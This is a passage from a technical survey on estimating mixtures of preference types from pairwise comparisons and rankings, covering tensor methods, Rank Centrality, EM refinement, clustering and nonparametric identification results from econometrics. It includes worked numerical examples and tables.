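The recovered profiles may contain entries outside the range from −1 to +1, so Oh and Shah first clip those entries to that range. They then apply Rank Centrality, which Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) developed for a single Bradley–Terry model.

Treat the items as points and draw a line between two items if the pool contains that pair. Let d_max be the largest number of lines at any item. A random walk moves from item i to a connected item j with probability

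(1/d_max) · w_j/(w_i + w_j),

which the estimated profile supplies, and otherwise stays where it is. It therefore moves more often towards preferred items. In the long run, the fraction of time that the walk spends at each item is proportional to the item's weight. At those proportions, the flow from i to j equals the flow from j to i, since both are proportional to w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j).

For the brevity type in the summaries example, the walk goes from A to B with probability 1/6 and from B to A with probability 1/3. Its long-run probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which are the weights 4, 2 and 1 scaled to sum to one.

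Estimated profiles rarely fit the Bradley–Terry form exactly. Suppose the estimated mean answer to "A or C" were 0.5 instead of 0.6, with the other two correct. The direct comparison would make A's weight three times C's, while the comparisons of A and C with B would make it four times C's. Rank Centrality gives a ratio of 3.3.

In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found that Rank Centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) later showed that both methods are optimal for identifying the best few items. These results are for independent comparisons. In a mixture, the inputs are estimates from the tensor step, and their errors depend on each other, so Oh and Shah proved a separate bound that requires only that the transition probabilities be close to the correct ones.

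### What the guarantee requires

Oh and Shah's guarantee requires three conditions. One is that M2 has rank r, which means the answer profiles are linearly independent and every type has a positive share.

The pool must also be large enough:

K ≥ C · r^3.5 · μ⁶ · (σ_1/σ_r)^4.5,

where σ_1 and σ_r are the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of M2, C is an unspecified constant, and μ measures incoherence. To compute μ, take the longest row of U and multiply its length by √(K/r). The smallest possible value is 1, when every question contributes equally to the space spanned by the profiles. A large μ means that a few questions carry much of the information. In Jain and Oh's extreme case, M2 has a single nonzero entry, on the diagonal. This would happen if people had a preference on one question and were indifferent on all the others. Every off-diagonal entry would be zero, so no algorithm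 could recover the missing one from them.

Finally, the pool must connect all the items in a graph with a large spectral gap. If the graph is disconnected, the comparisons can't determine the weights in one part relative to another. The spectral gap measures how quickly a random walk on the graph becomes independent of its starting point, and a small gap allows errors to build up along sparse connections. About n log n random pairs are enough to give a gap that doesn't shrink as n grows. The theorem excludes graphs in which the items form two groups and every comparison is between the groups. This rules out any chain of items, even though an analyst can compute a chain's weights directly from the profile.

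These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as Oh and Shah confirmed in their reply to conference reviewers. In the six-question example, μ = 1 and σ_1/σ_r = 9, so the condition on the pool requires about 220,000 questions times the unknown constant, even though six were enough with exact moments.

### The number of people

For types with similar shares and well-separated profiles, Oh and Shah summarize the requirement as about

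r^3.5 · n³ · (log n)⁴

people, provided that r is far below n^(2/7). This limit on r comes from the condition on the pool, since about n log n pairs must exceed r^3.5. Ignoring constants, n^(2/7) is 3.7 for 100 items and 7.2 for 1,000.

The formula describes how the required number of people grows but is of little use for planning a survey. With a constant of one, three types and 100 items would require 21 billion people. The exponent of r also appears too low when there are many types. It follows from the full theorem if all r eigenvalues of M2 are proportional to K, but they add up to at most K, so the smallest is at most K/r. Using K/r for each gives an exponent between 4 and 5.5. The change in exponent doesn't matter when the number of types is fixed.

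Oh and Shah calculate how many people are needed when questionnaires are short, for two equally common types whose weights are drawn at random between 1 and 2. If each item appears in about d pairs and everyone answers a fixed number of questions, their theorem requires on the order of (nd)³ log n people. If everyone answers a fixed fraction of the pool, it requires on the order of (nd)² log n. Asking each person only a few questions therefore raises the required number of people by a factor of about nd/m.

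The paper reports no experiments. All three reviewers asked for some, and one pointed out that tensor moment methods had a reputation for instability. Oh and Shah replied that their contribution was theoretical and that testing on real data was an important next step. Anandkumar and colleagues mention, however, that the power method gave reasonable results after about a dozen iterations on a related model of the topics in documents, even though the model did not fit perfectly.

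### Similar, opposed and rare types

Suppose two equally common types have profiles of the same length, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the profiles. The eigenvalues of M2 are then in the ratio (1 + c)/(1 − c), which is 19 for c = 0.9 and 199 for c = 0.99. Increasing c from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the required size of the pool by about 39,000 and one term in the bound on the number of people by more than 100,000.

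Oh and Shah describe profiles as sufficiently different if their cosine is below 1/(2r), or 0.25 for two types. Preference data may often fail this test, because people agree about many comparisons, such as those between a competent answer and a useless one. If two types both have a mean of 0.8 on 80 of 100 questions, and means of 0.8 and −0.8 on the other 20, their cosine is 0.6. They would have to disagree in this way on at least 38 questions for the cosine to fall below 0.25.

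The limit must apply to negative cosines as well. Readers who like brevity and readers who like detail have exactly opposite profiles, with a cosine of −1, so M2 has rank 1 and the algorithm cannot separate them, even though three judgments are enough to identify these types. If their actual shares were 60 and 40 percent, the algorithm run with r = 1 would return one type with a share of 2,500 percent.

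The failure comes from coding answers as +1 and −1, and Jain and Oh's coding avoids it. They record each answer with one 0/1 entry for every possible response, so a profile lists the probabilities of both options. For "A or B", the two types' profiles are then (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), which are linearly independent. Adding an artificial question that everyone answers +1 has the same effect. Either change also helps with a type that has no preferences, because its profile in Oh and Shah's coding is all zeros and contributes nothing to M2 or M3.

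Neither change helps if one type's mean answers are a blend of other types', as when moderates fall halfway between two camps. Anandkumar and colleagues suggest combining several observations into one, as Allman and colleagues do with blocks. Suppose the camps have means of 0.8 and −0.8 on each of two questions and the moderates have means of 0. The product of the two answers averages 0.64 in both camps and 0 among the moderates, so the moderates are no longer halfway between the camps. This approach requires more judgments per person, since three blocks of two questions take six.

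Blocks also help when there are more types than questions. Whitening requires r linearly independent profiles, and K questions allow at most K of them, or K + 1 with the artificial question. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) notes that this limit is a severe restriction for some mixture models but usually not for topic models, whose vocabularies are much larger than their number of topics. Preference surveys, too, usually have many more questions than types, and Oh and Shah's condition on the pool already requires this.

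Rare types make the smallest eigenvalue small. If the profiles are orthogonal and equally long, the eigenvalues are proportional to the shares, so with two types that have shares of 99 percent and 1 percent, the largest eigenvalue is 99 times the smallest. The sample bound also contains a factor of 1/q_min, where q_min is the smallest share. Jain and Oh believe this factor is unnecessary, because an algorithm should be able to ignore a type too rare to distinguish from noise. They leave designing such an algorithm to future work.

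### A low-rank model without types

Discrete types are only one way to describe what people have in common. Oh, Thekumparampil and Xu (2018), in *Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data*, give each person a row in a table of utilities, with one column for each item. They assume the table is close to low-rank, so a few underlying features explain most of the variation between people. One person may care mostly about price and another about appearance, with others anywhere in between.

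The estimate minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the observed rankings plus a penalty proportional to the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The penalty favours low rank while keeping the problem convex, so the optimization cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. For rank r, the total number of ranked items must be roughly r times the combined number of people and items, up to logarithmic factors. A lower bound shows that no method can do much better. In simulations with 50 people and 50 items, the error fell with the number of ranked items as the theory predicts.

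Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* that a mixture of r types is the special case in which everyone's row is one of r possibilities. They extend the approach to pairwise comparisons, including pools that contain only some pairs, such as cars with cars and watches with watches. Opposed camps pose no special problem, since one row can be the negative of another.

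The low-rank approach, however, needs more judgments from each person. Every row contains about r unknown numbers, so the judgments per person must grow with r, however many other people take part. The theorem of Oh, Thekumparampil and Xu assumes that each person ranks at least 24 items, whereas the tensor method can work with three judgments per person. A low-rank table predicts what a particular person will choose, but it doesn't give the number of types or their shares of the population. It is the better choice for personalized recommendations when people answer many questions and don't fall into distinct groups. The tensor method is better for estimating shares from a few answers per person, provided that people do fall into distinct types.

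### Newer algorithms

A later algorithm by Gordon and colleagues also relies on robust tensor decomposition but places weaker conditions on the profiles. It works with products of answers, which allows a type's profile to be a blend of other types' profiles. However, its running time and the number of people it needs can both grow exponentially with r. An older method by Feldman, O'Donnell and Servedio has no condition on the eigenvalues, but its running time is exponential in r³, according to Jain and Oh.

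The basic procedure has changed little. *Finite Sample Analysis of Tensor Decomposition for Learning Mixtures of Linear Systems* (2024) whitens a third moment, applies the robust power method and undoes the whitening, as Oh and Shah do, but for a different kind of mixture.

For language models, Li and Wang (2026) take another approach in *MoPLEx*. They fit a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, which extend Bradley–Terry to rankings, using an iteration similar to expectation-maximization. They note that such a mixture can become unidentifiable when the number of types exceeds half the length of the rankings, so they lengthen the rankings, for example with comparisons generated by a base language model. On the UltraFeedback and PERSONA datasets, the method improved clustering accuracy by 43.7 percent on average and ranking accuracy by 15.2 percent, compared with a single Plackett–Luce model or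 a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Comparisons generated by the base model are not the annotator's own judgments, so they can help determine the annotator's type only to the extent that the model's output reflects how people of that type would choose.

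## Spectral estimates as a starting point for expectation-maximization

The tensor method uses only part of the data. Ten yes/no questions produce 1,023 independent frequencies, but only 175 moments of order three or lower, and the method does not account for some of these moments being much noisier than others. Its estimates converge to the true types as the number of people grows, but often slowly. Expectation-maximization (EM) instead uses the full likelihood, which is the probability of everyone's complete set of answers. It improves an initial guess in rounds that never lower the likelihood, but a bad guess can lead to a bad fit. Statisticians therefore often get the initial guess from a spectral method, which is based on eigenvalues or singular values, and refine it with EM.

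How much EM helps depends on the length of the questionnaire. For two types and three questions, the seven moments already determine all eight frequencies, so EM improves on the spectral estimate only if the moments give impossible values, such as a negative probability.

### One round of EM

The E-step applies Bayes' rule to each person's answers, using the current estimates of the types. The probability of type a is

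z_a = q_a Π_k (1 + x_k P_ka)/2 ÷ Σ_b q_b Π_k (1 + x_k P_kb)/2,

where the products cover only the questions that the person answered. Skipped questions therefore need no correction, provided that people's reasons for skipping them have nothing to do with their type.

The M-step refits each type, counting each person in proportion to z_a. A type's new share is the average of z_a over everyone. For Bradley–Terry types, the new weights maximize

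Σ_people z_a Σ_judgments log(w_winner/(w_winner + w_loser)).

This is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in which some people's judgments count more than others'. In the summaries example, if a reader has a 0.96 probability of being the brevity type, each of their judgments counts 0.96 towards that type and 0.04 towards the detail type. Chidambaram and colleagues alternate between the same two steps when they train language models.

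The E-step can infer a person's type with more certainty when several judgments are linked to that person. Suppose two equally common types choose the first option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 on every question. Each time a person chooses the first option, the odds that they belong to the first type are multiplied by four, and each time they choose the second, the odds are divided by four.

| Judgments per person | Probability of type 1 if all answers are +1 | People whose more likely type is the wrong one |
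| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.985 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.999 | 5.8% |

EM does not need to classify everyone correctly, because it splits uncertain people between the types. But it does need some linked judgments. Population VI has exactly these two types, and people answer one question three times. Suppose the analyst knows the exact frequencies and starts with equal shares and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3:

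| Round | Type 1's probability, judgments linked | Type 1's probability, judgments anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.754 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.783 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.798 | 0.700 |

The EM estimate approaches 0.8 when judgments are linked by person, but stays at its starting value when they are anonymous. This happens because, without the links, any two types whose weighted average matches the population mean fit the data equally well. An analyst could easily mistake that starting value, which was only a guess, for a finding.

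### How EM gets stuck

EM converges to a stationary point, where another round changes nothing, but this may not be the best fit. For example, if the initial types are identical, everyone has the same probability of belonging to a given type, so the M-step makes the types identical again. If the types differ slightly, EM can separate them, but it may do so slowly. For two equal types and an evenly split question repeated m times, the gap between them initially grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)τ per round, where τ is the persistent disagreement. In population VI, τ is 0.36 and the gap initially grows by 72 percent per round. With τ = 0.02 and five repeats, it would grow by only 8 percent.

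Other stationary points attract every start in their neighbourhood. Suppose three equally large camps always answer five questions as follows:

| | Questions 1–2 | Questions 3–5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camp 1 | first option | first option |
| Camp 2 | second option | first option |
| Camp 3 | second option | second option |

Suppose EM starts with two types that both match camp 1 and a third that blends camps 2 and 3. The third type always chooses the second option on questions 1 and 2 and splits evenly on the rest. The E-step assigns camp 1 to the two matching types and camps 2 and 3 to the third, and the M-step then reproduces the same three types. This fit gives camp 2's answers a probability of 1/12, although a third of the population gives them. If the starting values differ by a few percentage points, EM still returns to the same poor fit.

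The usual remedy is to run EM from many random starts and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. Zeng, Gu and Xu (2021) point out in *A Tensor-EM Method for Large-Scale Latent Class Analysis with Binary Responses* that this can take a very long time on large datasets. They start from a tensor estimate instead, and report that EM then typically converges in very few rounds. To get this estimate, they divide the questions into three groups and require the types' answer probabilities to be linearly independent within each group. Each group therefore needs at least as many questions as there are types, so three types require at least nine questions in total. Allman and colleagues need only five in total, because they also use products of answers within a block.

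### Hidden labels and hidden types

The best-developed theory for this combination comes from crowdsourcing, where several workers label the same items and the true labels are unknown. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, study this problem, which has the same structure as linked judgments:

| Crowdsourcing | Preference data |
| --- | --- |
| Item | Person |
| Item's true label | Person's type |
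| Worker | Question |
| Label a worker gives an item | Person's answer to a question |
| Worker's error rates for each true label | Types' answer probabilities on a question |

The dataset records which item each label refers to, just as linked preference data record who gave each answer. The N items correspond to the N people, and the m workers to the m judgments per person.

Zhang and colleagues split the workers into three groups and average the labels that each group gives an item. They use tensor decomposition of these averages to estimate each group's average error rates and the frequency of each true label. They then estimate each worker's error rates from the second moments between that worker's labels and another group's average. These estimates are the starting point for EM.

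The method changes in two ways for preferences. The averaging assumes as many possible answers as hidden labels, so with yes/no questions it can handle only two types. For more types, the analyst has to keep the answers within a group separate, as Zeng and colleagues do. Matching the labels across groups relies on workers choosing the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Preference types have no right answers, but the analyst can avoid the matching by decomposing the tensor once and using second moments to find the same types' answers to the other questions.

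If the initial error rates are accurate enough, one round of EM identifies every true label with high probability. In the notation of preference types, the squared error in type a's answer probabilities on a question is then at most of order

log(mr)/(π q_a N),

where π is the fraction of people who answer the question. No method can improve on 1/(π q_a N), so the bound is optimal apart from the logarithm. An analyst who knew everyone's type could not do much better. How close the types are to being linearly dependent does not affect this final error, but it strongly affects the number of people that the proof requires for the start. That number grows as 1/σ¹³, where σ is the smallest singular value of the second moments between groups, so halving σ multiplies it by about 8,000.

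The theorem does not apply to short questionnaires. It requires m, the number of judgments per person, to grow at least as fast as log N / D, where N is the number of people and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per question between the two most similar types. With 10,000 people, log N / D is about 11 judgments per person if the two types have answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and about 114 if they have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, ignoring constant factors. With three or five judgments, EM can still estimate the types, but some people will remain impossible to classify and the theorem no longer guarantees the optimal rate.

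In experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared the tensor start with a simpler one, in which the majority vote on each item served as its initial label. These are the percentages of labels that each method got wrong on five real datasets:

| Dataset | EM from tensor start | EM from majority vote | Majority vote alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird species | 10.09 | 11.11 | 24.07 |
| Textual entailment | 7.12 | 7.12 | 10.31 |
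| Document quality | 29.80 | 30.02 | 34.86 |
| Dog breeds | 16.89 | 16.66 | 19.58 |
| Web search relevance | 15.86 | 15.74 | 26.93 |

EM made a clear difference, but it hardly mattered whether it started from majority vote or the spectral estimate. The two starts also performed almost identically on simulated data with 100 workers and 1,000 items. But majority vote is a good start because most workers are trying to report the same truth. Preference data have an equivalent only if the analyst already knows what divides people and can, for example, sort readers by how often they choose the shorter summary. Without such knowledge, a spectral start should matter more than it did here.

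Probabilities estimated from moments can be negative, which was also a problem on the real datasets, so Zhang and colleagues raised negative or very small values to a minimum of 0.000001. The minimum has to be positive because EM cannot change a zero. If a type has zero probability of giving an answer, EM assigns nobody who gives that answer to the type, so the estimate stays at zero. The choice of minimum affected results after one round of EM but not after convergence.

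When two types are exactly opposed, pairs of answers are enough to start EM. The average product of answers k and l is then P_k P_l, regardless of how common each type is, so replacing the covariances in C12·C13/C23 with these averages gives P_1². Zhang and colleagues use this formula for workers who are equally accurate on every label, and it requires far fewer items than the general method.

### Clustering people by their answers

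Another way to start EM is to sort people into groups with similar answers and fit each group separately. This is difficult when each person answers only a few questions from a large pool, because two people may have no questions in common. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, solve this by giving each person a score for every item, the number of times they preferred it minus the number of times they rejected it. Someone who picks A over B and A over C scores 2 for A and −1 each for B and C. People who compared different pairs can still have similar scores.

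With n items, the scores reduce n(n − 1)/2 possible comparisons to n numbers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this removes most of the noise but preserves most of the distance between types. Wu and colleagues then project the scores onto their r leading singular directions, cluster the people, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to each cluster. They prove that if a small fraction of a cluster's members belong in another cluster, the error in its estimated weights is at most proportional to that fraction, plus the usual sampling error.

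When the numbers of people and items are similar, the method needs about r² judgments per person, multiplied by powers of logarithms, to place all but a small fraction of people correctly. For three types, 1,000 items and 1,000 people, the logarithms raise this to about 3,000 judgments per person, even if the formula's constant is one. Adding people does not reduce this number, because each new person also has to be classified.

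The tensor method needs many fewer judgments from each person than clustering does, but far more in total. Wu and colleagues calculate that Oh and Shah's tensor algorithm needs on the order of r^1.5 · n³ judgments per type to estimate the weights, while clustering needs on the order of r · n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

With short questionnaires, clustering gives biased estimates however many people take part. If the analyst sorts population VI by the majority of each person's three answers, the two groups choose the first option 84 and 16 percent of the time. The true figures are 80 and 20 percent. The estimates are off because some people gave mostly answers typical of the other type and were put in the wrong group. EM corrects this bias by splitting people whose type is uncertain between the types. Starting from 84 percent, its estimate falls to 81.1 percent after one round and 80.3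 percent after two.

Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, combine clustering with EM for complete rankings. They convert each ranking into a list of all its pairwise comparisons, project the lists onto a few leading singular directions and cluster the results. Within each cluster, they convert how often one item beats another into a difference in log-weights and fit these differences by least squares.

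Nguyen and Zhang prove an error bound for this starting point when the types are equally common and differ on only some of the items. If the number of such items grows at least as fast as some power of n, the error shrinks as more people take part, and clustering works without EM. If it grows much more slowly, some people stay in the wrong cluster however many take part, and the estimate is guaranteed only to be near the truth. Whether EM can converge to the truth from there remains open. Earlier theory guarantees that it does from a sufficiently close start if the model is correct and the types are distinct enough, but Nguyen and Zhang leave to future work the question of how close is sufficient for Plackett–Luce types.

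Their M-step maximizes the exact likelihood with a weighted random walk similar to Rank Centrality. The table compares their method with EM-CML, a version of EM whose M-step treats all the pairwise comparisons in a ranking as independent. Higher log-likelihoods are better.

| Dataset | Items | Test log-likelihood, exact | Test log-likelihood, EM-CML | Seconds, exact | Seconds, EM-CML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
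| Sushi | 10 | −13.64 | −14.00 | 746 | 25 |
| Films | 25 | −49.19 | −50.10 | 3,710 | 2,470 |
| Films | 100 | −325.87 | −329.63 | 11,500 | 27,200 |
| Films | 200 | −787.24 | −799.04 | 24,500 | 81,300 |

An older exact algorithm reached almost the same likelihood on 25 films but took 63,000 seconds, and it ran out of time on 50. Nguyen and Zhang derived the rankings of 200 films from ratings, after filling in the missing ones with a low-rank model, so nobody actually ranked all 200 films.

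These figures are weak evidence of the spectral start's value. In simulations with 100 items, it gave consistently better initial estimates than random values or a moment method. But Nguyen and Zhang then gave the same start to every version of EM, so later differences came from the M-step. The advantage in accuracy also may not carry over to pairwise judgments, because the M-step of EM-CML is already exact if a person's judgments are independent given the type.

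Lyu and Gu's *Spectral Clustering with Likelihood Refinement for High-dimensional Latent Class Recovery* (2025) proves a more recent guarantee for yes/no answers. Their method clusters people spectrally, then updates the assignments once using the likelihood. For long questionnaires, it achieves the best possible worst-case accuracy in assigning people to types, and under mild conditions it classifies everyone correctly with high probability. Like the crowdsourcing theorem, this result relies on many answers per person, so neither guarantees that EM will succeed when many people each answer three or five questions.

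### When more types make the fit worse

In a simulation of preference data for language models, EM performed poorly with five judgments per person. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) used survey responses from 200 real people to build 200 artificial personas. They prompted a language model with each persona's survey summary to get the probability that the persona would prefer one chatbot response to another, then fitted a vector of 2,880 feature weights to each persona's probabilities. They then drew 4,000 simulated people from the personas and generated five judgments for each.

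The goal was to estimate the direction of the population's average preference vector, not to recover the personas. An EM algorithm with two types came closer than a single model fitted to everyone, but its estimates got worse with three and five types. Aouad and colleagues suggest that this may be because dividing people among more types leaves less data for each, or because EM stopped at a poor stationary point.

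The starting point was uninformative because the algorithm created the initial types by adding random noise to the pooled estimate, so the first assignment of people to types was largely arbitrary. But the shortage of data seems severe enough to explain the decline on its own. With five types, there are on average 4,000 judgments to estimate each type's 2,880 weights, compared with 10,000 when there are two types. Five judgments also reveal little about a person, because two random personas' probabilities of choosing a given response differed by only 10 percentage points on average. If two types chose the first option with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 on every question, the majority of five answers would identify a person's type only 59 percent of the time.

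The algorithm also assigned each person entirely to the best-fitting type, which can create types where none exist. For example, if everyone is indifferent and answers one question five times, sorting people by their majority answer produces one group that chooses the first option 69 percent of the time and another that chooses it 31 percent of the time. Ordinary EM, which keeps the probabilities from the E-step, would be a fairer test of linked judgments.

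Training likelihoods could help to separate the two explanations. A model with three types can reproduce any fit with two, so its maximum training likelihood is at least as high. If EM reaches a lower training likelihood with three types than with two, it has stopped at a poor stationary point. If the training likelihood rises while the estimate gets worse, the more likely cause is that the model has too many types for the data. Another test would be to start EM from groups based on the personas' true preference vectors, which would rule out a poor start as the cause.

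The sign estimator proposed by Aouad and colleagues ignores who gave each judgment and searches for the preference vector that predicts the most judgments correctly, so it doesn't need types. It recovers the direction of the average preference vector if people's preferences are symmetrically distributed around that average. In the simulation, it outperformed EM with two, three and five types. With 200,000 judgments, its estimate was 41 degrees from the true direction, against 63 degrees for the pooled model. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, in which the method also predicted preferences better than several methods that model groups of users. Fitting types can therefore be unnecessary for estimating an average, but the sign estimator cannot show which groups exist or how large they are.

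## Results from panel econometrics on repeated measurements

Economists face the same problem with panel data, which follow the same households or workers over several periods. Each worker may have an unobserved type that affects their earnings every year, and economic theory rarely specifies how earnings are distributed within each type. Economists therefore ask what the data determine without assuming a shape for these distributions. A finite mixture of types is nonparametrically identified if, without that assumption, the joint distribution of a person's measurements determines each type's share and its distribution on every measurement, up to relabelling the types.

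A single probability describes a type's answers to a yes/no judgment, so there is little to assume about the shape of their distribution. Such assumptions matter more for slider ratings and response times, where each type has a distribution over many possible values.

### Two types and any kind of answer

Hall and Zhou (2003), in *Nonparametric estimation of component distributions in a multivariate mixture*, were motivated by diseases that no test can diagnose definitively. For these diseases, a researcher has several imperfect test results for each patient but no record of who was ill. Hall and Zhou assumed that there are two types of patient and that test results are independent given the patient's type, but they assumed nothing about how each test's results are distributed.

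Let f_1 and f_2 be the population's densities on two measurements and f_12 their joint density. Let a_k and b_k be the two types' densities on measurement k. Then

f_12(x, y) − f_1(x) f_2(y) = q_1 q_2 [a_1(x) − b_1(x)] [a_2(y) − b_2(y)].

This is the covariance formula for two types, C_kl = q_1 q_2 d_k d_l, with curves in place of the gaps d_k. From the left-hand side, which is observable, the analyst can learn the shape of the difference between the types on each measurement but not its size, because doubling one difference and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. Hall and Zhou prove that two numbers remain free, within limits that keep the densities from becoming negative. Yes/no answers to two questions also leave two numbers free, so even infinitely detailed ratings do not reduce that number.

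A third measurement adds two more products of this kind, and the joint density of all three gives a quadratic equation for the remaining unknown. Its two solutions describe the same population with the types' names swapped. The proof requires every pair of measurements to be dependent in the population.

Dependence is a weaker requirement than nonzero covariance. Suppose readers rate how much better one summary is than another, from −1 to +1. One type uses both ends of the scale equally often and the other stays near the middle, so both average zero on every question. The ratings on different questions then have zero covariance, but an extreme rating on one question predicts an extreme rating on the next, and three ratings are enough to identify the types. However, the two types may differ only in how they use the scale, not in which summaries they like.

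Illness also varies in severity, so conditional independence can easily fail. Test results may be independent among patients with equally severe disease but dependent among the ill as a group, because the most severe cases score high on every test. Hall and Zhou give examples with continuous variation within a type in which no number of measurements identifies the model, even if the analyst knows the distribution of severity. The same problem could arise if the strength of the preference varies within the type that prefers brevity.

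To estimate the types, Hall and Zhou give every observed value a weight for each type, then choose the weights and the share that best reproduce the observed joint frequencies. With 500 people and three measurements, this means fitting 2,995 free parameters. If the measurements are bounded, the errors in the share and in the types' cumulative distributions still shrink as 1/√N, the usual rate for a model with a fixed number of parameters.

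Hall and Zhou tested the method on 250 simulated datasets of 500 people each, drawn from two types with normally distributed measurements. It often matched maximum likelihood with normal distributions and sometimes clearly beat it, especially in estimating the distributions of a rare type. That is surprising, since the normal model was correct. One possible explanation is that the EM procedure they describe gives both types the same initial means and variances, and EM cannot separate types that start exactly identical. If they used that start in the simulations, the comparison is unfair to the normal model. When the types were close together, doubling the sample to 1,000 people hardly improved the nonparametric estimates.

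### Three continuous answers for any number of types

Hall and Zhou saw no straightforward way to extend their result to three or more types. In *Nonparametric inference in multivariate mixtures* (2005), Hall, Neeman and colleagues argued that for any number of types, r, some finite number of measurements is enough. Their upper bound on that number grows like 6r ln r, which is about 138 for ten types. Allman and colleagues reduced the number to three for any r, provided the types' distributions are linearly independent on every measurement.

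Their proof cuts each continuous scale into intervals and applies Kruskal's theorem to the resulting table. The cuts must keep the types' distributions linearly independent. Suppose some nontrivial weighted combination of the types' cumulative distributions is zero at every cut chosen so far. Since the distributions are linearly independent, the combination is nonzero somewhere else on the scale, and a new cut there rules it out. After finitely many new cuts, no such combination is left. All three Kruskal ranks then equal r, the number of types, and Kruskal's condition, 3r ≥ 2r + 2, holds whenever r is at least 2. Adding a cut at any other point does not lower the ranks, so the argument recovers each type's cumulative distribution at every point of the scale.

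The linear independence condition is easier to satisfy with ratings than with yes/no answers. On a yes/no question, moderates who pick each option half the time look the same as an even blend of two opposed camps. On a slider, the moderates' ratings cluster in the middle, while the blend's ratings cluster at both ends. Three slider ratings per person can therefore identify all three types. Coarser scales limit the number of types. A seven-point scale, for example, allows at most seven linearly independent distributions.

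Allman and colleagues also prove a version in which each measurement is a list of numbers that may depend on each other in any way. The choice, rating and response time on one question can then count as a single measurement, as long as three such measurements are independent given the type. Response times can violate this condition because a fast reader answers every question quickly, which makes the measurements dependent given the type unless reading speed is part of what distinguishes the types.

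The same theorem allows a whole session to count as one measurement. A person's mood may affect all their answers in a session, provided that, among people of the same type, mood in that session is unrelated to answers in the other sessions. This requires people to come back at least twice. If some types are more likely to return than others, the estimated shares describe the people who returned, not everyone who started.

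### Working out which type is which

Hu (2008), in *Identification and estimation of nonlinear models with misclassification error using instrumental variables*, studied survey variables that people misreport. Suppose some respondents misstate their education. Their true education is the hidden type, and their report is one measurement of it. A second indicator of education and an outcome such as wages can provide the other two measurements. Hu diagonalizes a matrix, as in Jennrich's argument, and the eigenvectors give the distribution of reports for each true level of education. Like Allman and colleagues, Hu warns that counting equations and unknowns is not enough to show that these distributions can be recovered.

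Eigenvectors come in no particular order. This doesn't matter when the types have no names, but Hu has to know which eigenvector belongs to the graduates. If people are always more likely to tell the truth than to misreport, the largest entry of each eigenvector shows the true level. Alternatively, the analyst can assume that the outcome moves in one direction with the true value, for example that average wages rise with education. With this second assumption, Hu needs almost no restriction on how people misreport.

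A preference survey could use the truth-telling assumption by asking readers directly whether they prefer short or detailed summaries. With two ordinary judgments from each reader as well, researchers could use the answers to label the types and the eigenvectors to estimate how often readers of each type misdescribe themselves.

The hidden variable can also be continuous, for example how strongly someone prefers brevity. Hu and Schennach (2008), in *Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models*, replace eigenvectors with eigenfunctions. To fix the scale of the hidden variable, they assume the measurement error has a mean, median or mode of zero at each true value. In *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models*, Hu treats several continuous traits at once and lets the errors be correlated. The method arranges third-order moments in a tensor and uses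 Kruskal's theorem to show that the tensor's decomposition is unique.

Assumptions about measurement error can change an empirical study's conclusion. *A Generalized Model of Misclassification Errors and Labor Force Dynamics* (Feng, Hu and Sun, 2025) allows for the possibility that Americans who misreport their employment status in one survey keep doing so in later ones, and that true status depends on more than its previous value. Contrary to earlier studies, the paper finds that the raw data understate how often people change status.

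### Different questions for different people

If everyone answers the same three yes/no questions, the answers can identify only two types. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, show how to identify more types from three periods of choices. In their setting, a person chooses from a fixed set of actions each period, such as buying milk or not, and the choice depends on covariates such as the price. Three periods are enough if the covariates take at least as many values as there are types, the types respond to them differently enough, and the covariates change over time in the same way for all types.

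The extra information comes from comparing people who faced different sequences of covariate values. Each sequence adds equations about the same types. With d possible values and m periods, the number of equations grows like d^m.

For preference data, the covariate is the question itself. Suppose there are three types and five questions. Everyone answers question 1. A coin flip decides whether a person answers question 2 or 3, and another decides between questions 4 and 5. Each person therefore gives three judgments. These are the types' probabilities of choosing the first option:

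| Type | Share | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The analyst sees none of these numbers, only how often people give each combination of answers. Let T be the 3 × 3 table of how often people choose the first option on both the row's question and the column's question, among those who received both. One row and one column impose no condition. T₊ is the same table, but counts only people who also chose the first option on question 1. Each cell below gives the entry of T, then the entry of T₊:

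| | No condition | Question 4 | Question 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No condition | 1; 0.59 | 0.56; 0.388 | 0.52; 0.296 |
| Question 2 | 0.54; 0.366 | 0.36; 0.2712 | 0.24; 0.1584 |
| Question 3 | 0.58; 0.368 | 0.344; 0.2416 | 0.328; 0.1952 |

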